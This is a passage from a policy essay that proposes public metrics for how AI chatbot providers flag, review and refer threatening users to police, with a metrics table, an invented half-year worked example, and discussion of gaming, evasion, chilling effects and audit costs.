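A breakdown by basis should also cover the facts of each case. Cheon and colleagues argue that a company should normally refer a threat only if it is imminent and aimed at an identifiable person, place or group. They allow a narrow exception when the user has made concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon, without naming a target or a date. A provider could therefore publish separate counts of referrals that involved an identifiable target, a time frame, a weapon or other preparations, or none of these. Readers would then see how much a provider uses the flexibility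 that OpenAI has claimed since early 2026.

### The metrics

The table lists 16 metrics. The fifth column shows which of the five questions for an outside check each metric helps answer: number, threshold, accuracy, fairness between groups of users, or whether practice follows published policy. "New" marks metrics that are in neither the proposals above nor the Santa Clara Principles.

| Metric | Unit | Breakdowns | Who sees it | Question | Origin |
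|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations scanned | Share of all conversations | Product, type of danger | Public | Number | New |
| Flags | Accounts | Source, type of harm, language | Public | Number, fairness | Santa Clara Principles; Oduro |
| Automatic closures | Accounts | Type of harm, risk score | Public; scores for auditors only | Number, policy | New |
| Human reviews | Accounts; number of reviewers | Language, type of harm | Public | Number, fairness | EU template for reviewers; otherwise new |
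| Dismissals | Accounts | Language, type of harm | Public | Threshold, fairness | New |
| Warnings and bans | Accounts | Rule broken, country | Public | Number | Santa Clara Principles; Bommasani and colleagues |
| In-depth investigations | Accounts | Type of harm, result | Public | Threshold | New |
| Police referrals | Accounts and people | Basis, country, what the provider sent | Public; small counts for researchers | Number, threshold, policy | New |
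| Recommended referrals that managers refused | Accounts | Reason | Public total; files for auditors | Policy | New |
| Alerts to parents or trusted contacts | Accounts | Type of concern, age group | Public | Number, threshold | New |
| Time to decision | Hours, as median and 95th percentile | Stage, country | Public | Fairness, policy | Oduro |
| Outcomes of referrals | Accounts | Confirmed, unfounded, inconclusive, unknown | Public; by language for researchers | Accuracy, fairness | New |
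| Notices to referred users | People | Sent, delayed, withheld | Public | Policy | Cheon and colleagues for the notice; the count is new |
| Appeals | Accounts | Decision, result | Public | Accuracy | Santa Clara Principles; Bommasani and colleagues; Oduro |
| Sampled error rates | Share of re-read cases | Stage, language, type of harm | Public by stage; the rest for researchers | Accuracy, fairness | Bommasani and colleagues; Oduro |
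| Changes of threshold | Dated entries | Old wording, new wording, measured effect | Public, on the day | Threshold, policy | Oduro for model changes; otherwise new |

OpenAI's transparency page has no worldwide figure for any of these rows. It does give counts of CyberTipline reports, but those should stay in their own section because combining the two would obscure the much smaller number of referrals.

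The share of conversations scanned matters more as companies build chats they can't read. Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in May 2026 in which its AI processes the conversation inside hardware that Meta can't see into, according to Christakis. If a tenth of a provider's users moved to such a mode, the provider couldn't flag their conversations, and its flags and referrals might fall by a tenth without anyone being safer.

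The row on refused recommendations comes from British Columbia's allegation that OpenAI's leaders overruled staff who wanted to call the police. The New York University proposal summarised by the Social Science Research Council would require checks on whether a provider had followed its escalation policy. An investigator doing these checks should probably start with refused recommendations, because there are few of them and someone in the company already thought each one serious.

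Reports need to date each change of threshold because companies announce these changes in scattered places. OpenAI told the Canadian government in February 2026 that it had made its criteria more flexible. It included this in a public notice in April but left it out of the privacy policy it updated in September. Bommasani and colleagues point to US financial reporting, in which companies file quarterly and annual reports but must separately disclose sudden events such as a bankruptcy. An AI provider could likewise announce a new threshold on the day it takes effect, and give separate figures for the parts of the reporting period before and after that date.

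A provider that changes its referral criteria could also measure the effect of the change. Suppose investigators judge the same 200 past cases under both sets of criteria, and would refer 48 under the old ones and 72 under the new. The change by itself then raises referrals by about half. If the published total doubles, something else must have changed too, such as the detection software.

### An invented half-year

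The following invented figures show what one edition of such a report could look like for a provider that flags 500,000 accounts in six months.

| Stage | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500,000 | |
| Closed automatically | 430,000 | 86% of flagged |
| Reviewed by a person | 70,000 | 14% of flagged |
| Dismissed | 52,000 | 74.3% of reviewed |
| Warned | 9,000 | 12.9% of reviewed |
| Banned | 8,000 | 11.4% of reviewed |
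| Investigated in depth | 1,000 | 1.4% of reviewed |
| Referred to police | 240 | 24% of investigated |

The 430,000 closed accounts and the 70,000 reviewed ones add up to 500,000, and the four results of review add up to 70,000. If the provider had published 51,000 dismissals instead, readers would notice that 1,000 accounts were missing and could ask about them. Those accounts might be waiting for a decision or belong to a category the provider had left out, such as temporarily paused accounts.

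This check works only if the provider counts accounts at every stage, because the totals won't add up if it switches to conversations or people partway through. It can report the number of people separately. For instance, the 240 referred accounts might belong to 231 people if some users had several accounts. The provider also has to record tips from users and outsiders as flags, or investigations that began with a tip would have no matching flag in the table.

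Each account should also appear only once among the results of review. Suppose the 1,000 investigations end in 240 referrals with a ban, 560 bans without a referral and 150 dismissals, with 50 cases still open. The provider has then banned 8,800 accounts, 8,000 after an ordinary review and 800 after an investigation. Putting 8,800 in the table's "banned" row would count those 800 accounts twice, so the provider should publish that total outside the table.

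OpenAI says reviewers can dismiss a flag or "deprioritize" it. A deprioritized case might wait forever without anyone formally closing it, so the provider should count it as open until someone does. Each report should start with the number of cases left open at the end of the last one, so that readers can see if the backlog is growing.

OpenAI says publicly that trained staff assess each flagged account or conversation. The first row of results would test that claim. If OpenAI published a table like this one, with 86% of flags closed automatically, either the claim would be wrong or "flagged" would have to mean something narrower than readers assume.

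The number of reviewers shows how much time each account could get. Reviewing 70,000 accounts in about 130 working days means 538 a day. With five reviewers working eight hours, each account gets about four and a half minutes, which is very little for reading a long conversation and looking for patterns over time. With 50 reviewers, each gets about 45 minutes. The languages reviewers speak also matter. Bommasani and colleagues noted that X's first report under the EU's rules listed over 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English and at most two for each of several other languages, including Polish and Italian. A provider with similar staffing could have a respectable average and still leave Polish threats unread for days.

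The provider also breaks down its 240 referrals by the facts of the case. Of these, 180 had an identifiable target, 130 a time frame, and 90 a weapon or other preparations. Some referrals had more than one of these, so the counts add up to more than 240. Twenty had none of the three. An auditor should read those 20 first, because in them the provider relied most on its own prediction of what someone might do.

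Outcomes are the weakest part of the report. The provider knows how 90 of its 240 referrals ended. Of those, 25 (28%) were unfounded, meaning that police looked into them and found no danger. The outcomes of the other 150 are unknown. Until more outcomes arrive, the unfounded share of all referrals could be anywhere from 10% (25 of 240), if none of the 150 was unfounded, to 73% (175 of 240), if all of them were.

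The 28% is probably too low. Police have a reason to call the provider back when they arrest someone and need more evidence, but little reason to call when the report was a false alarm, such as a user who was writing a novel. If so, the unknown cases include a higher share of false alarms than the known ones. A provider that published only "28% unfounded" would look better than it should without stating anything false.

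Reports need an "inconclusive" category for cases like that of the Brazilian farmer. Counting such cases as unfounded would make referrals look less accurate than they are, and counting every arrest as a confirmed danger would make referrals look more accurate.

Outcomes also arrive late. A referral made in June may have no outcome until the following spring. The provider should therefore report each outcome under the half-year in which it made the referral, and update the old figures in every new edition. Otherwise a reader might compare this period's referrals with the outcomes of the previous period's referrals.

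None of this measures how many dangers the provider missed. If one in 10,000 of the automatically closed accounts belonged to someone dangerous, the software would have closed 43 such cases without anyone reading them. Auditors should therefore re-read samples of automatic closures as well as dismissals.

### Distorted decisions and evasion

Publishing any figure creates a risk that staff will start working towards it. If managers want fast decisions, reviewers may approve whatever the software suggests. If managers want fewer unfounded referrals, investigators may refer only the most obvious cases. A provider that fears another Tumbler Ridge may refer nearly everything.

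Providers will game these metrics to some extent, and the best defence is to publish figures that get worse when a provider games the others. Suppose the provider halves its referrals to 120 by keeping only the strongest cases. The share of its referrals that prove unfounded will probably fall, but it will then have investigated 880 accounts without referring them. That is few enough for an auditor to read every file and report how many should have gone to the police. A case like the Tumbler Ridge killer's would probably be among those 880.

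Providers should also publish the age of their oldest undecided case, because other measures of speed can miss long delays. A provider could decide 69,000 of the 70,000 reviews within an hour and leave the 1,000 hardest for a week. It could then truthfully report that it meets a one-hour target 98.6% of the time, and even its 95th percentile would be under an hour. Nobody should set a target for the number of referrals, because nobody knows how many there should be.

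Pairing figures in this way depends on outside audits. A report that gives counts without audited error rates is easier to game, and early reports will probably lack those rates.

Detailed reports could also teach dangerous people how to avoid detection. Someone who learns that a target, a weapon and a date lead to a referral can leave out the date. Cheon and colleagues propose that companies disclose which facts determine whether they make a referral, but keep the detection algorithm secret.

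Keeping only the algorithm secret is a sensible compromise. Most people planning an attack could guess that naming a victim and a date is risky, but few could guess how the software scores a vague message.

Companies already accept this risk in a setting where evasion is more likely. Teenagers who want to hide self-harm from their parents have a strong motive to learn what triggers an alert. Meta still says publicly that its alerts cover clear references to a teenager hurting themselves, that staff will check every flagged chat before an alert goes out, and that it will alert the parent when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Companies can be equally specific about referrals.

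Providers should share some details only with the auditor. If a public table showed that the software misses 40% of threats in one language, an attacker who speaks that language could use it. The provider could fix the problem first and publish the old rate in the next edition. Even so, a careful attacker will learn something from any honest report. The added risk seems small, since such a person can also switch to a chatbot that nobody monitors.

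### People who stop confiding

Detailed figures might also deter people who need help. Oduro reports that users in Data & Society's research treated chatbots as private places to talk about shame, grief and anxiety that they felt unable to share elsewhere. A headline about 500,000 flagged accounts could make some of them stop confiding in chatbots.

There is some evidence for this kind of effect. Cheon and colleagues cite Penney, who found that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after the Snowden leak, and Marthews and Tucker, who found that people searched less for terms they thought might interest the government. They also cite Richards and colleagues, who found that fear of coercive intervention led some patients to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. But these people were reacting to surveillance or the threat of intervention, not to a table showing how rarely it happens.

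Such a table might reassure more people than it scares. Users now mostly hear about referrals through arrests or episodes such as the armed police call-out in Strasbourg that Christakis discusses. OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter come to about one for every 4.5 million weekly users. That rate makes the company look good because most users never mention violence. In the invented half-year, the provider referred about one in 2,100 flagged accounts. This rate is still low, and it is more relevant to someone who has just typed something alarming.

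Suicidal users would benefit most from a separate row for self-harm cases referred to police. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it wasn't referring such cases. A count of zero published every six months would be better evidence of that than an old blog post, and users would have a right to know if the count wasn't zero.

It is an open question whether the figures would reassure people on balance. Researchers could study this by showing the figures to some users and not to others, then asking both groups what they would tell a chatbot. But secrecy is a poor way to keep people talking, because it works only as long as they believe their chats are more private than they are.

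### Silent police forces and small companies

A critic could fairly object that the row for outcomes will stay mostly empty. Police often won't tell a provider what happened after an escalation, perhaps to protect an investigation or the suspect's privacy, and the provider can't make them.

The provider can make answering easier by putting a case number on each referral and asking, after 90 days, only which of the table's outcome categories applies. It can also follow up on a random sample instead of every case. Suppose it picks 50 of its 150 unknown cases and phones the police forces until it has an answer for each. If 20 of the 50 turn out to be unfounded, about 60 of the 150 probably are. Adding the 25 already known gives 85 out of 240, or 35%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. This narrows the range from 10–73% to roughly 28–42%.

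The sample has to be random, and nearly all the police forces have to answer. If only the forces that made arrests replied, the results would be as biased as before but look more scientific. Where police refuse to answer, the provider should report those outcomes as unknown and widen the range of its estimate.

The last objection is cost, which Bommasani and colleagues partly concede. They note that social media companies have had to invest heavily in their reports, and they didn't try to estimate the cost for AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor are less concerned. In the Knight First Amendment Institute article, they argue that a company only has to analyse a small sample of interactions, that software can do much of the sorting, and that the moderators companies already employ could do the rest. They are right about common problems, such as bad medical advice, but a small sample won't find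 planned murders because they are far too rare.

Producing the counts should take little extra work, since a provider that reviews accounts already has to record its decisions and would only need to add them up twice a year. Re-reading cases takes more time, but smaller companies have fewer to re-read. At five minutes each, a sample of 10,000 dismissed flags takes about 830 hours, or nearly half a year of one person's work. A small company that dismissed only 600 flags could have an auditor read all of them in 50 hours. Planted test conversations take the same amount of work regardless of company size, so small companies could share a set.

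Small companies should not be completely exempt, because danger doesn't depend on size. When Australia's regulator questioned four companion services, two had no dedicated safety staff. Such a company could fill in most of the table quickly, since its human reviews, investigations and referrals would all be zero. Parents and regulators would then learn that no one at the company was reviewing conversations.

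Measuring errors also exposes companies of every size to legal risk. If an audit finds that reviewers dismissed half of the dangerous cases, the families of later victims will quote it in court, while a company that never measured its errors has no such findings to hand over. Voluntary reports will probably omit error rates for this reason. A legal duty to measure them, if it survived a free-speech challenge, would remove this incentive to avoid measuring.
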